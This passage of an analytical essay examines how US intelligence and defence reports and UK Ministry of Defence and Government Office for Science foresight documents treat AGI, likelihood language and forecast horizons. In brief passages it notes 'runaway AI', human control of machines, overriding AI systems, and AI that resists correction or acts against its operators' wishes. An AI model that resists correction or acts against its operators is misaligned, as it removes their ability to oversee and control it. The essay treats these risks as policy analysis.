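The economics chapter comes closer to a view on AGI, though the council may not have intended it. The 2017 edition had left open whether AI would create new work for the people it displaced, as earlier machines had. In 2021 the council judged that new technologies were likely to create more jobs than they destroyed over the next 20 years. It based this on past episodes and cited a World Economic Forum estimate that automation would create 97 million jobs and displace 85 million by 2025.

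If "likely" means 55 to 80%, the council left a 20 to 45% chance that new technologies would not create more jobs than they destroyed. That chance includes every scenario in which AGI arrives in time to cause a net loss of jobs, so the forecast implies a probability of at most 45% for those scenarios combined. But this is weak evidence of what the council believed, because analysts who project from past episodes may never have considered AGI.

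The council seems to have seen the difficulty. It noted that automation, which had mostly replaced people such as machine operators and office clerks, might increasingly affect doctors, lawyers, engineers and university staff. In a box headed "Could 2040 be jobless?", it also reported that some economists wondered whether rapidly improving machines might cause more persistent job losses. It gave no likelihood for this possibility, the one that AGI would make most serious.

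### Who advised the council

The National Intelligence Council had access to people who knew the arguments about AGI. In the acknowledgements, it thanks Jason Matheny as one of the experts who reviewed or contributed to early drafts and outlines. Matheny had directed the intelligence community's advanced research agency and published on reducing the risk of human extinction. Other contributors included James Manyika, who had studied automation and employment at the consultancy McKinsey, and DJ Patil, a former chief data scientist of the US government.

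The acknowledgements don't name any AI laboratory, but the list is incomplete, and the unnamed "technology leaders" who helped the council choose which technologies to cover could have come from one. The council does name 38 scholars who joined the political scientist John Ikenberry in its workshops and gave feedback over three years of research. Most of them specialised in international relations, so they were much better equipped to judge how China might respond to an American breakthrough in AI than whether the breakthrough will happen.

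The council also exchanged ideas with official foresight teams abroad, including Britain's DCDC, Policy Horizons Canada and the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System. Any agreement between their reports on AGI is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the teams had worked separately.

### Five scenarios without AGI

The five scenarios in the National Intelligence Council's *Scenarios for 2040* do not include AGI. They start from three questions: how severe global challenges will be, how states and other actors will engage with the world, and what states will prioritise. None of these questions is about how far technology will advance.

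AI plays a small part in two of the scenarios. In "Renaissance of Democracies", research on AI, biotechnology and other technologies leads to an economic boom, and by the mid-2030s the United States and its allies are the world leaders in several fields, including AI. In "Separate Silos", the world has split into rival blocs, and advances in AI help keep some of them economically viable.

The other three scenarios don't mention AI. In "Competitive Coexistence", the United States and China compete for technological dominance, but the council doesn't specify in which technologies. In "A World Adrift", technology fails to solve the world's problems. The "existential threat" in "Tragedy and Mobilization" is a global famine that follows climate disasters and the collapse of major fisheries.

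The National Intelligence Council meant two of its scenarios, "Separate Silos" and "Tragedy and Mobilization", to depict radical change after severe global shocks. AGI would have been an obvious candidate for another such shock, and the report's structure may explain its absence. The council used the scenarios to explore key uncertainties, but it placed technology among the structural forces, which it described as "somewhat knowable or forecastable with data". It called AGI's emergence unclear in that part of the report but did not explore this uncertainty in the scenarios.

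A separate AGI scenario might have taught planners little about trade or alliances, because so much else would change if machines could do most mental work. But the council could have added AGI to one of its existing scenarios. In "Competitive Coexistence", for example, trade between the United States and China helps keep the risk of a major war low. Planners could have asked whether that would still hold if one country was about to build AGI first.

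## The unpublished 2025 edition and US official assessments since

Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, cancelled the eighth edition of *Global Trends* in 2025, after the National Intelligence Council had drafted it. It is unclear whether the draft mentioned AGI. The intelligence community's public threat assessment for 2026 covers AI but not AGI. Congress, however, required the Pentagon in a December 2025 law to study the path to AGI and report by the end of January 2027. Neither the 2026 assessment nor the law gives a probability or a date for AGI.

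### How the series stopped

In August 2025 ODNI issued a fact sheet on "ODNI 2.0", a plan to cut the office by nearly half and save more than $700 million a year. As part of the plan, Gabbard was abolishing the Strategic Futures Group, which mainly wrote *Global Trends*. ODNI accused the Group of neglecting its purpose and wrote that "elements of the Intelligence Community's deep state" had used it to push a partisan agenda. Gabbard's team had reviewed the draft 2025 report and concluded that it violated "professional analytic tradecraft standards" to promote an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

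A report can contradict a president's priorities without breaking tradecraft standards, because the evidence may contradict them too. An analyst can also break the standards in a report that any president would like, by hiding weak sources or ignoring other explanations. ODNI's analytic standards, ICD 203, forbid analysts to shape their work to suit a policy, so the draft's analysts would have broken them if they had started from an agenda and bent the analysis to fit it. ODNI quoted nothing from the draft and didn't specify which standards the draft violated, so outsiders can't check the accusation.

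Saving money doesn't seem to have been the main reason. ODNI listed expected savings of $7 million to $40 million a year for each of four other bodies it was closing or shrinking, but gave no figure for the Strategic Futures Group.

Former officials gave the *New York Times* another explanation, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. They said the report's material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's case for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that *Global Trends* had ever pursued a political agenda and said the country might be less prepared for threats such as climate change without it. Sullivan isn't a neutral judge, because analysts usually do much of the work on each edition under the outgoing administration, in this case his own.

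Paul Pillar, a former senior intelligence analyst, wrote in The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* that the reports are probably more detached from current policy debates than anything else the intelligence community produces, apart from answers to narrow technical questions. The reports look 15 to 20 years ahead and identify problems without proposing solutions.

Pillar is right that the format leaves little room for advocacy, but choosing which problems to include is also political. A report with a chapter on climate change and a paragraph on AGI encourages officials to worry more about climate change. Pillar also based his argument on the earlier editions, which make the accusation less plausible but can't show what was in the draft.

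The climate explanation fits ODNI's complaint about the president's priorities. But it relies on former officials' accounts, which nobody can check against the unpublished draft.

The dispute doesn't show how the draft assessed AGI. ODNI's complaints didn't mention AI, and the subject former officials raised was climate change. The draft presumably gave AI more space than *Global Trends 2040* had, since it was written after ChatGPT had made AI a major political subject, but it didn't necessarily include an estimate for AGI. In 2021 the council defined AGI and put it in a chart but still called its emergence "unclear". Publishing the eighth edition would at least have shown whether the council had changed its mind after four years of rapid progress.

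ODNI didn't announce a replacement for the series. Its fact sheet named no office for long-range forecasting, although for most of the other bodies it named one that already did similar work or would take the work over, often the National Intelligence Council itself. It is unclear whether another office has since taken on the job, and ODNI's list of the series ends with *Global Trends 2040*. Straight Arrow News points out that reviving the series would be slow, because a new administration would have to hire a team and gather the data before publishing anything.

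The fact sheet also covers the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies. Gabbard told it to invest in solutions to near-term problems "rather than investing in long-term concepts" that might prove irrelevant. So *Global Trends* was one part of a general reduction in the intelligence community's long-range work.

### What a one-year threat assessment can say about AGI

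The intelligence community still publishes an Annual Threat Assessment, which Congress requires. The National Intelligence Council prepares it with the other agencies. Unlike *Global Trends*, it is the community's official view, but it mainly covers threats in the coming year.

Because of this difference in time horizon, an analyst could reasonably leave AGI out of a one-year threat assessment while thinking it will probably arrive within a few decades. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 3% chance that AGI will arrive in any given year, which is "remote" on ODNI's scale. Over 20 years, the same annual chance gives a total of about 46%, which ODNI would call "roughly even". The gap would be wider if the analyst expected the annual chance to rise as the technology improved.

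The U.S. Intelligence Community's *2025 Annual Threat Assessment* (2025) has no separate chapter on technology. Its table of contents lists criminals and terrorists first, then China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. AI comes up as something these countries use or want. According to Defense One, the report covers Russian deepfakes, Russia's use of AI against drones, and China's strategy to become the "most influential AI power by 2030". None of this concerns AGI, but the table of contents and Defense One's account are not enough to establish that the whole report leaves AGI out, so its level is unsettled.

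The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) gave AI and quantum computing a separate chapter in its 2026 assessment and called AI "a defining technology for the 21st century". The report doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, which puts it at level 1, below *Global Trends 2040*.

The 2026 assessment's definition of AI includes systems that fall short of AGI, though it may resemble a definition of AGI. It describes AI as enabling machines "to simulate human learning, comprehension, problem solving, creativity, and autonomy", without specifying how well a machine must do any of these things. A program that simulates comprehension badly would qualify, and so would one that writes excellent poems but can't plan a journey.

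The document came closest to the usual concerns about AGI in its statement that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". It also warned that engineers must reduce the risks of AI autonomy before anyone deploys it broadly. These are recommendations about how to build and use AI, and they don't estimate how likely a loss of control is. They apply as much to a badly designed drone as to a system that could outthink its operators.

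The one-year focus doesn't fully explain why AGI is missing, because the assessment looks much further ahead on other subjects. It projects that the number of missiles able to threaten the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. It also says that Iran has developed space-launch vehicles that it could use to build a long-range missile by then, if it decided to. The assessment allows for threats where "a near-term focus may help head off greater threats in the future", and someone who took AGI seriously could easily argue that it belongs in that category.

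Missiles are easier to project than AGI because analysts can count them, watch the factories, and know roughly how long it takes to build more. Quantum computing is a better comparison because it also involves a machine that doesn't exist yet. The 2026 report discusses a "cryptographically relevant quantum computer", meaning one powerful enough to break the encryption that protects bank records and government secrets. It notes that no country had built one, describes the damage it could do, and calls the timeframe for moving to quantum computing "unclear". The council had handled AGI in much the same way in 2021. If the 2026 report had treated AGI the same way, it would have reached level 3.

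The report may have left out AGI because AGI is harder to define than a machine that breaks a particular kind of code. Another possible reason is that the report is about threats to the United States, and many of the leading developers are American companies. The analysts may also have put their views in a classified document, since the National Intelligence Council offered policymakers "additional information in a classified setting". The omission is therefore weak evidence that the analysts thought AGI was far off or hadn't considered it.

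The AI section contains no likelihood words, although they are common in the rest of the report. For example, the report says that China "probably will continue" seeking the conditions for eventual unification with Taiwan without a war, and that hostile cyber activity will "almost certainly" go on. Its statement that AI's impact "will increase during the coming years" is hard to dispute and almost impossible to test.

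A short estimate would have fitted the format. For example, "AGI is very unlikely before March 2027" would have meant a 5 to 20% chance. If the intelligence community published such an estimate every March with a new date, readers could compare them to see how its view was changing.

### A law that orders a study of AGI

Congress has asked the Pentagon for something more like a long-range outlook. The annual defence authorisation act, which became law on 18 December 2025, includes a section on an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee". An earlier Senate bill called it the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", according to Congress Docket's summary of the bill. The committee's duties in the final act still cover AGI.

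AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text. The Secretary of Defense had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, and it has to meet at least once every three months. Four of its duties mention AGI by name:

- It must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence".
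- It must analyse the "forecasted trajectory", over several time horizons, of technologies that could enable AGI. These include today's most advanced models, AI agents, new kinds of chip and computers modelled on the brain.
- It must assess where America's adversaries are heading with AI, including any attempt to develop AGI.
- It must analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI, including AGI, and develop ways to defend against it.

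The committee also has to consider how people could override an AI system, and how advanced AI would affect commanders.

Lawfare, a website on national security law, describes the section as requiring senior officials to "forecast AI development". This slightly overstates the requirement. The law requires the committee to analyse a forecasted trajectory, which it could do by summarising other people's forecasts. The law doesn't require a probability or a date. The committee could comply by describing each technology, noting that experts disagree, and concluding that the timing of AGI is uncertain.

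The law also doesn't define AGI. It defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", but leaves the committee to decide what would count as AGI. That choice could change the answer by years, because AGI would arrive earlier if it only had to do most office work than if it also had to make original scientific discoveries. The law is at level 2 because it mentions AGI without defining it, though the committee's report could still reach a higher level.

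Most of the committee's members are very senior. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and the second-ranking officers of the armed services also have seats. These people can change budgets and training, so the Pentagon would find a warning they wrote themselves harder to ignore than a chapter in *Global Trends*. But they already have demanding jobs, and those jobs don't make them good at forecasting AI. The services also compete for money, so each has a reason to prefer a forecast that favours its own programmes. The Secretary can add other members, and forecasters would be a sensible choice.

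In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act and list the committee among the most notable. Many of the others are meant to speed up the military's use of AI. The study of AGI is thus a small part of a law mainly concerned with existing systems.

On 3 March 2026, four weeks before the deadline for setting up the committee, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the committee's importance for competition with China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). It is unclear whether Hegseth met the deadline, and the law doesn't require him to announce that he has.

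The Deputy Secretary must send the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027, so the Pentagon wouldn't be late if there were no report in December 2026. The Pentagon must publish the report in unclassified form, but it may include a classified annex. Officials could easily put their assessment of China's progress towards AGI in the annex, leaving the public with a general discussion of the technology.

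Congress asked for only one report, and the committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027, so the study is a poor substitute for a series such as *Global Trends*. Even if the committee carefully estimates when AGI will arrive, nobody will be required to revise that estimate as the evidence changes.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Gabbard's successor, Jay Clayton, has a much more direct role in AI policy than she had. On 4 October 2026, President Trump put him in charge of a new White House task force, the "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton, a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, had become intelligence chief only two months earlier. The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026) notes that he has no background in the technology industry.

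The task force is mainly a coordinating body. According to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), Trump wants it to keep the United States ahead in AI and manage the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Michael's post also gives him a seat on the AI Futures Steering Committee, so he could share any forecasts it makes with the White House.

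According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, Clayton's group must also report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role. If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, one day after the Pentagon committee's.

As described, the remit doesn't require Clayton to estimate when AGI will arrive or how likely it is. A report on risks could include such an estimate, or it could discuss fraud, hacking and job losses without looking more than a year or two ahead.

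The group's early work was also about the present. Gold (2026) reported in mid-October, in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, that the group was concentrating on how to use current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. The Justice Department then set up its own task force, partly to work with Clayton's. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists its duties, which include organising investigations and recommending enforcement priorities, but not forecasting.

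As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton oversees the National Intelligence Council and could ask it for a National Intelligence Estimate on AGI without using the task force. The council would have to state likelihoods. These estimates concentrate on foreign countries, but analysts could at least judge when China might develop AGI.

However, Clayton now has an interest in the answer. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that the task force answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff and aims to keep the United States in the lead. Clayton has publicly argued that "the risk of not being first is high" and has opposed calls to pause AI development.

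An estimate that AGI was decades away would weaken Clayton's argument for hurrying, and an estimate that developers would probably lose control of it would help people who want a pause. Analysts who reached either conclusion would have to present it to a superior who had publicly taken the other side. There is no sign that Clayton has pressured anyone, and his involvement also has an advantage, because an intelligence chief who needs to know when AGI might arrive is more likely to ask. But readers would have good reason to look closely at the evidence behind any estimate that supported his policy.

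In an executive order of 29 September 2026, Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. Eastern Eye reports that, according to the order, the older term no longer adequately describes today's leading systems. If agencies apply the order literally, the new term will also cover narrow AI, such as the email spam filters that the council gave as an example in 2021. The task force's name therefore doesn't mean that the government expects superintelligence in the usual sense.

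The order will make later documents harder to interpret. If an official writes in 2027 that "Super Intelligence will transform warfare by 2035", readers may think the date is for machines that surpass people. Under the new vocabulary, the sentence would be about AI in general and would stay at level 1. The order also calls for a proposed federal definition of the term. If that definition covers systems already in use, "Super Intelligence" will officially exist already, and officials who want to discuss AGI will need another word for it.

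## The UK Ministry of Defence's Global Strategic Trends

The British series looks about 30 years ahead, ten years further than its American counterpart, but its latest edition contains less about AGI. *GST 7* (2024), by the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC), doesn't mention AGI in its summary or technology chapter, but it forecasts that AI will probably outperform people at image-based tasks by 2030 and calls AI that develops itself "not an implausible development". In the fifth and sixth editions, DCDC declined on principle to assign probabilities to any of its findings.

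| Edition | Looks ahead to | Most relevant statement on AI | Level for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 2040 | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Fifth (2014) | 2045 | Unmanned systems "likely" to be as common as computers | Unsettled |
| Sixth (2018) | About 2050 | "Harnessing artificial intelligence" heads a list of 16 focus areas | Unsettled |
| Seventh (2024) | 2055 | AI "likely" to surpass people on image-based tasks by 2030 | 1 for the summary and the technology chapter |

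Because DCDC refuses to assign probabilities, the fifth and sixth editions are very unlikely to give their own percentage for AGI. They could still define AGI, call it unlikely, or quote someone else's forecast.

### Likelihood words without percentages

The web page for the Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends (fourth edition)* describes the years to 2040 as "a time of continuing transition". It is unclear whether that edition tied its likelihood words to percentages. While the edition was current, the ministry had a scale on which "may" means anything from 10 to 60%. If DCDC used that scale, a sentence such as "AGI may emerge by 2040" would have been a numerical estimate, though an extremely loose one. That range covers all or part of four categories on the American scale, from "very unlikely" to "likely".

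The UK Ministry of Defence did not assign probabilities to its findings in the fifth or sixth edition of Global Strategic Trends. In the sixth, it explained that describing the next 30 years takes "extrapolation and imagination", so figures would be "simplistic, and probably misleading". It urged readers to be open to "possibility not probability". The seventh edition does not repeat this explanation, and its account of its method includes no table of likelihood terms.

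The objection to figures is partly right. If DCDC had put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 37%, readers would have assumed that someone had calculated it. But a table that ties words to broad ranges avoids this problem, which is why British intelligence analysts use one. DCDC dropped the percentages but kept the words, so readers of *GST 7* have to guess whether "likely", which appears throughout, means the 55 to 75% of the government's Probability Yardstick or something vaguer.

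DCDC also gave numbers on other subjects. According to the UK government's *Horizon Scanning* (2014), a blog post on the fifth edition, DCDC expected a world population of between 8.3 billion and 10.4 billion by 2045. A range like this is a sensible way to express uncertainty over 30 years. AGI is much harder to project than population, but DCDC could have expressed the greater uncertainty with a wider range.

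The sixth edition uses a chart as a substitute for probabilities. It plots 16 focus areas by the size of their impact and how uncertain it was that the impact would happen, drawing partly on a crowd-sourced survey. Larger circles mark the areas on which assessments varied most.

The circles are useful because they show disagreement among experts, which is one of the most important facts about AGI and which a single percentage would hide. But the chart can't replace an estimate of likelihood. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance and someone who gives it a 70% chance are equally uncertain whether it will happen, so they would put it at the same point on the uncertainty axis. The chart also has only one circle for AI, so it can't separate the near-certain spread of ordinary AI from the much more doubtful arrival of AGI.

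### From common robots to AI as a tool

DCDC launched the fifth edition on 30 June 2014. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD identifies future strategic trends* lists automation among its themes, alongside health, education, transport and others. There was no separate section on technology as a whole because the ministry thought it so important to every subject that it discussed it wherever it came up.

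Organising by theme is reasonable for computers, which affect hospitals and armies differently. It works poorly for AGI, because the question of how capable machines will become in general doesn't belong to any one theme. A discussion of work might assume that robots will serve customers by 2045, and a discussion of war might assume that they will fight, without either addressing whether one machine could do both.

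The fifth edition's best-known forecast on the subject, as summarised in a UK government post, is that unmanned systems are "likely to be as ubiquitous as computers are today" by 2045. The post defines these systems as able to carry out complex tasks without an operator's direct involvement. The forecast is fairly easy to test by counting robots in 2045, but it could come true without AGI if single-purpose machines such as delivery drones and cleaning robots became that common.

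By the sixth edition, AI had become a subject in its own right. "Harnessing artificial intelligence" is the first of the 16 focus areas, which the UK Ministry of Defence chose because of their potential for "profound change to humanity". "Harnessing" means putting something powerful to work for people, so the word does not fit AI that pursues aims of its own.

The UK government's *Are you ready for the trends that will shape tomorrow* (2018), a blog post on the sixth edition, predicts that processing power, data and connectivity will grow exponentially, and that this growth will drive the development of AI and "the ability to solve problems of increasing complexity". The forecast is confident but has no end point, so it is compatible with machines reaching human ability in 2035 or still being well short of it in 2050.

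The way DCDC chose its topics may have worked against AGI. The UK Ministry of Defence began work in early 2016 by reviewing previous editions. It also searched online for literature published since 2014, and measured interest in each topic by the number of publications on it. It added ideas from an online survey, and participants in a workshop then settled on 39 topics, to which the researchers later added three. Counting publications favours subjects that already have many researchers. AI had plenty in 2016, but AGI had few, and many academics thought it slightly disreputable. Outsiders had a chance to correct for this by raising AGI in the survey or at the workshop.

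### AI in the seventh edition

Technology is one of the six "drivers of change" in *GST 7*. DCDC expects growth in sensors, data and processing power to improve "virtually every area of human endeavour" and to spread automation and AI through societies and economies. It also lists "big questions" on which the future depends. On technology, it asks whether Moore's Law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) will still be relevant, how far the physical and virtual worlds will blur, and whether people will think and behave differently. It doesn't ask whether machines will match people. It is much more direct on geopolitics, where it asks whether China will overtake the United States.

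The fullest discussion of AI takes up about three and a half pages of the chapter on information and technology. Most of it is about existing systems or modest extensions of them, such as AI that runs on a phone or watch without an internet connection, biased recruitment software, deepfakes and digital copies of dead actors.

In one passage of *GST 7*, DCDC judges it "likely" that AI will surpass humans "on image-based tasks by 2030". The forecast is hard to score because it doesn't specify which tasks. Software had already made fewer errors than a human tester on a leading image-recognition benchmark in 2015, nine years before the report came out. In 2024, however, the best models still failed at simple visual puzzles, such as counting how often two lines cross.

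DCDC supports this forecast about pictures with a July 2023 news item headlined "AI vs Human Reasoning: GPT-3 Matches College Undergraduates". But GPT-3 couldn't process images, and the researchers had to turn picture puzzles into text before it could attempt them. The study was about reasoning by analogy. People use this in almost every kind of mental work, so the study is evidence about general ability, which bears on AGI.

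Some of the other forecasts are surprisingly conservative. DCDC suggests that by 2055 language software "may be helping to break down language barriers", but hundreds of millions of people were already using online translation tools a decade before the report came out.

### AI that develops itself

The closest *GST 7* comes to discussing AGI is one sentence, which describes generative AI able to "self-code or self-develop" as "not an implausible development" in the longer term.

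Writing computer code and self-development are different abilities. AI systems could already write working code in 2024, and a system that does so may only save a programmer some time. A system that develops itself would design a better version of itself, which might then design a better one still. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human ability far behind. Many people who worry about AGI worry mostly about such an explosion.

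DCDC draws milder conclusions. It suggests that self-coding AI could transform the computer games industry and lead to "virtual space holidays" and jobs in virtual worlds. But it also imagines algorithms that know more about people than people know about themselves, and it expects wide debate over the moral and legal implications.

AGI does appear in the report's sources, however. Earlier in the same section, DCDC mentions "self-developing artificial intelligence with reasoning and interpretative skills" and cites an *MIT Technology Review* article, "AI is learning how to create itself", about researchers who hope this approach will lead to AGI. So at least one member of DCDC's team had probably read about AGI, and the report includes the idea without naming it or discussing its usual implications.

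"Not an implausible development" is also vague about probability. The phrase is not on the Probability Yardstick, and people could reasonably use it for a 5% chance or a 50% one. "In the longer term" doesn't indicate whether DCDC means before 2055.

DCDC handled nuclear fusion, another unproven technology, better. The same chapter of *GST 7* calls fusion less mature than ordinary nuclear power and says that even if companies start selling fusion power by 2035–40, it may supply only a small percentage of the world's energy by 2055. This gives planners an early date and a limit on the effects without claiming that fusion will succeed. Planners could have used or disputed a similar sentence on AGI, such as "Even if a company builds AGI by 2040, most armed forces may still be adapting to it in 2055."

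DCDC also extrapolates boldly where it has data. It projects that the world's output of data could surpass 32,500 zettabytes a year by 2055, based on a rise from 2 zettabytes in 2010 to an expected 181 in 2025. (A zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes.) The calculation seems to be wrong. Output grew about 90-fold in 15 years, so at the same pace it would grow another 90-fold by 2040 and 90-fold again by 2055, to around 1.5 million zettabytes. Multiplying 181 by 180 (2 × 90) instead of 8,100 (90 × 90) gives roughly DCDC's figure. The mistake doesn't matter much, but readers can find it because DCDC gives a number and shows where it came from, whereas they can't check its view of self-developing AI in this way.

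### Who decides, and who is in control

*GST 7* predicts that machines will take over much of the physical work and calculation, leaving people to concentrate on "creative and strategic decisions". This forecast seems to assume that AGI won't arrive, because AGI could by definition make most of those decisions too. People might still keep those decisions for themselves, by law or preference, but *GST 7* doesn't make that argument.

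The forecast has no date beyond "in the future", so it implies at most that DCDC didn't expect AGI to take over such work within the period it was considering. It is weak evidence even of that, because DCDC took the idea from a 2018 McKinsey article, written before anyone had seen a chatbot draft a poem or a business plan. James Manyika, who co-wrote the article, also contributed to the American *Global Trends 2040*, so the two governments were relying partly on the same person. The forecast also fits poorly with DCDC's remark, a few pages earlier, that generative AI can compose media.

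The technology chapter's warnings about control concern people using technology against each other. Governments may use sensors to monitor and manipulate their citizens, criminals may hack a brain implant and alter its owner's decisions, and someone may deliberately build bias into an AI system. DCDC also worries that AI is developing faster than the rules that govern it, but doesn't discuss AI that resists correction or acts against its operators' wishes. In the nearest passage, on driving licences, DCDC suggests that drivers may need a test to show that they can still take over when an autonomous car fails.

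This leaves out the risk that the US National Intelligence Council had called "runaway AI" three years earlier. DCDC had some reason for its priorities, since misuse of AI was already happening in 2024 and a machine out of control was still hypothetical. But the chapter looks ahead to 2055, and DCDC includes hypothetical developments in other fields, such as a cure for ageing and newly engineered species.

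### Five pathways that don't depend on AGI

The scenarios in the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the seventh edition developed from a model with two axes. One runs from powerful states to companies, cities and other groups holding much of the power. The other runs from cooperation to competition. DCDC had developed the model for the sixth edition after readers complained that trends gave too linear a view of the future. It then added five pathways showing how the world might get from the present to the futures the model describes.

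In the ministry's summaries, none of the five pathways depends on AGI. Technology appears mostly as a subject of regulation. In the first pathway the world agrees on rules for it, in the third China takes the lead in setting standards, and in the fifth a network of companies does the regulating. The "existential threats" that push states to cooperate in the first pathway are climate change, organised crime, weapons of mass effect, a deadly pandemic and disruption in space, but not AI.

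This choice is easy to defend because the pathways are about how states and other groups share power, and a planner can add AGI to any of them. AGI fits most naturally into the fifth, in which governments fail and other groups, including networks of companies, take over their functions. A company that owned the first AGI could speed that up considerably, or provoke governments into taking the company over.

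But omitting AGI from the five worlds in *Global Strategic Trends* can affect other documents. The ministry's *Future Operating Environments 2040* rates features by how many of those worlds they appear in. If AGI appears in none of them, it can't be a "good bet" or a "probable bet", however likely it is. It could be included only as an unlikely development with profound consequences, and readers might think AGI had been judged unlikely when no one had made that judgement.

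DCDC's method leaves the same gap for AGI as the American one. *GST 7* starts from trends, which DCDC defines as patterns of change that analysts can already discern, and uses scenarios to explore how the world might depart from them. AGI would be a sharp departure from any trend in jobs or military power, so it belongs with the scenarios, which DCDC built around geopolitics instead.

### What a 30-year horizon changes

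Leaving AGI out is much harder to justify in a report to 2055 than in one to 2030, because AGI probably won't be developed by 2030. Suppose DCDC ignored any event with less than a 5% chance of happening before a report's end date, and that the chance of AGI were the same every year. It could then leave AGI out of a report from 2024 to 2030 if the chance were below about 1 in 120 a year, but for a report to 2055 the chance would have to be below about 1 in 600 a year. Very few people who study AI are that confident that AGI won't happen.

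In January 2024, eight months before the seventh edition came out, Katja Grace and colleagues published a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The figure deserves caution because the 50% date was 2116 when the survey asked about automating every occupation, which should amount to nearly the same thing. Even so, a 50% date eight years before DCDC's 2055 horizon was a strong reason to discuss AGI.

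The long horizon also matters because military equipment stays in use for decades. Britain's new Dreadnought-class submarines are due to enter service in the early 2030s and serve for about 30 years, so their designers have to consider the 2050s now. Global Strategic Trends leaves open whether AGI will arrive by 2055, a period that covers most of the submarines' working lives. A report that looked only as far as 2030 would have told the designers almost nothing about the years when the submarines will be in use.

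Forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they look, which is why DCDC avoided probabilities in the sixth edition. The seventh edition, published in 2024, looks ahead to 2055, about the same span as from 1993 to 2024. In 1993, no computer had beaten a reigning world chess champion in a match, and few experts would have given a useful probability for a program like ChatGPT by 2024. This is a fair argument against giving a precise figure for 2055, but it doesn't justify leaving AGI out. If anything, it is a reason to include an AGI scenario.

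The editions are also hard to compare because their time horizons differ. For example, an analyst who has believed since 2014 that AGI is equally likely to come before or after 2050 would have rated it less likely than not in the fifth edition, which runs to 2045. In the seventh, which runs to 2055, the analyst would rate it more likely than not without having changed their mind. To show whether its view was changing, DCDC would have to assess the likelihood of AGI by the same date, such as 2045, in each edition.

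### The update of September 2025

The UK Ministry of Defence updated the web page for the seventh edition on 18 September 2025, but nothing indicates that DCDC revised anything about AI. The ministry's change note reads "FOE 35 removed", which refers to *Future Operating Environment 2035*, an older document based on the fifth edition. In March 2026 the ministry added a link to that document's successor.

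*GST 7*'s text on AI was already partly out of date when the report was published. It calls Google's chatbot "Bard", a name Google had dropped seven months earlier, in February 2024. The sixth edition came four years after the fifth, and the seventh came six years after the sixth. At that pace, the next edition would appear between 2028 and 2030, and the forecast date for image-based tasks could pass before then.

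## UK government AI scenarios from 2023 to 2026

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence and does much of the civil service's foresight work, has produced two sets of scenarios for AI in 2030. In one of the five scenarios it wrote in 2023, a company claims to have built AGI. The five newer scenarios, in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), don't use the term, but three of them describe AI that meets the office's definition of AGI. Both sets are at level 4, meaning they develop AGI in a scenario. The office didn't estimate how likely any of the ten scenarios was.

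### The argument for setting AGI aside

The UK government published *Future risks of frontier AI* in October 2023 to prepare for the international AI safety summit it hosted the next month. The office consulted more than 50 experts and wrote the report. "Frontier AI" was the government's term for general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day, such as GPT-4.

The office defined AGI as "human-level or higher performance across most cognitive tasks" and noted that debate had intensified over "whether or when" anyone might achieve it. The experts it spoke to gave dates from 2025 to 2070, and some said never. Several people at leading AI companies thought some form of AGI was possible within 5 to 10 years, or by 2028 to 2033. In published surveys from 2011 to 2022, the dates given for a 50% chance of human-level AI ranged from 2040 to 2068.

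All of these forecasts come from outside the office. The office itself judged that AGI is "not inevitable", which is consistent with any probability below 100%.

The office also warned that many of the experts who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, because a reputation for powerful models attracts investors. Independent researchers mostly couldn't examine the models to check. This is a good reason to discount the companies' forecasts, but not to ignore them, since their staff had seen models that nobody else had. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind contributed to the office's paper, as did staff from OpenAI and Anthropic.

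The office then argued that a focus on AGI "may not be productive". Its reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A model's risks and benefits come from what it can do and how people use it.
2. Whether a model counts as AGI depends on how many kinds of task it can do as well as a person.
3. A model could far surpass people at a few dangerous tasks while lagging behind them at many others. It would then be dangerous without being AGI.
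4. Governments should therefore watch for particular capabilities instead of waiting for AGI.

The third step is clearly right, because a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus would be a serious threat even if it couldn't do many everyday tasks.

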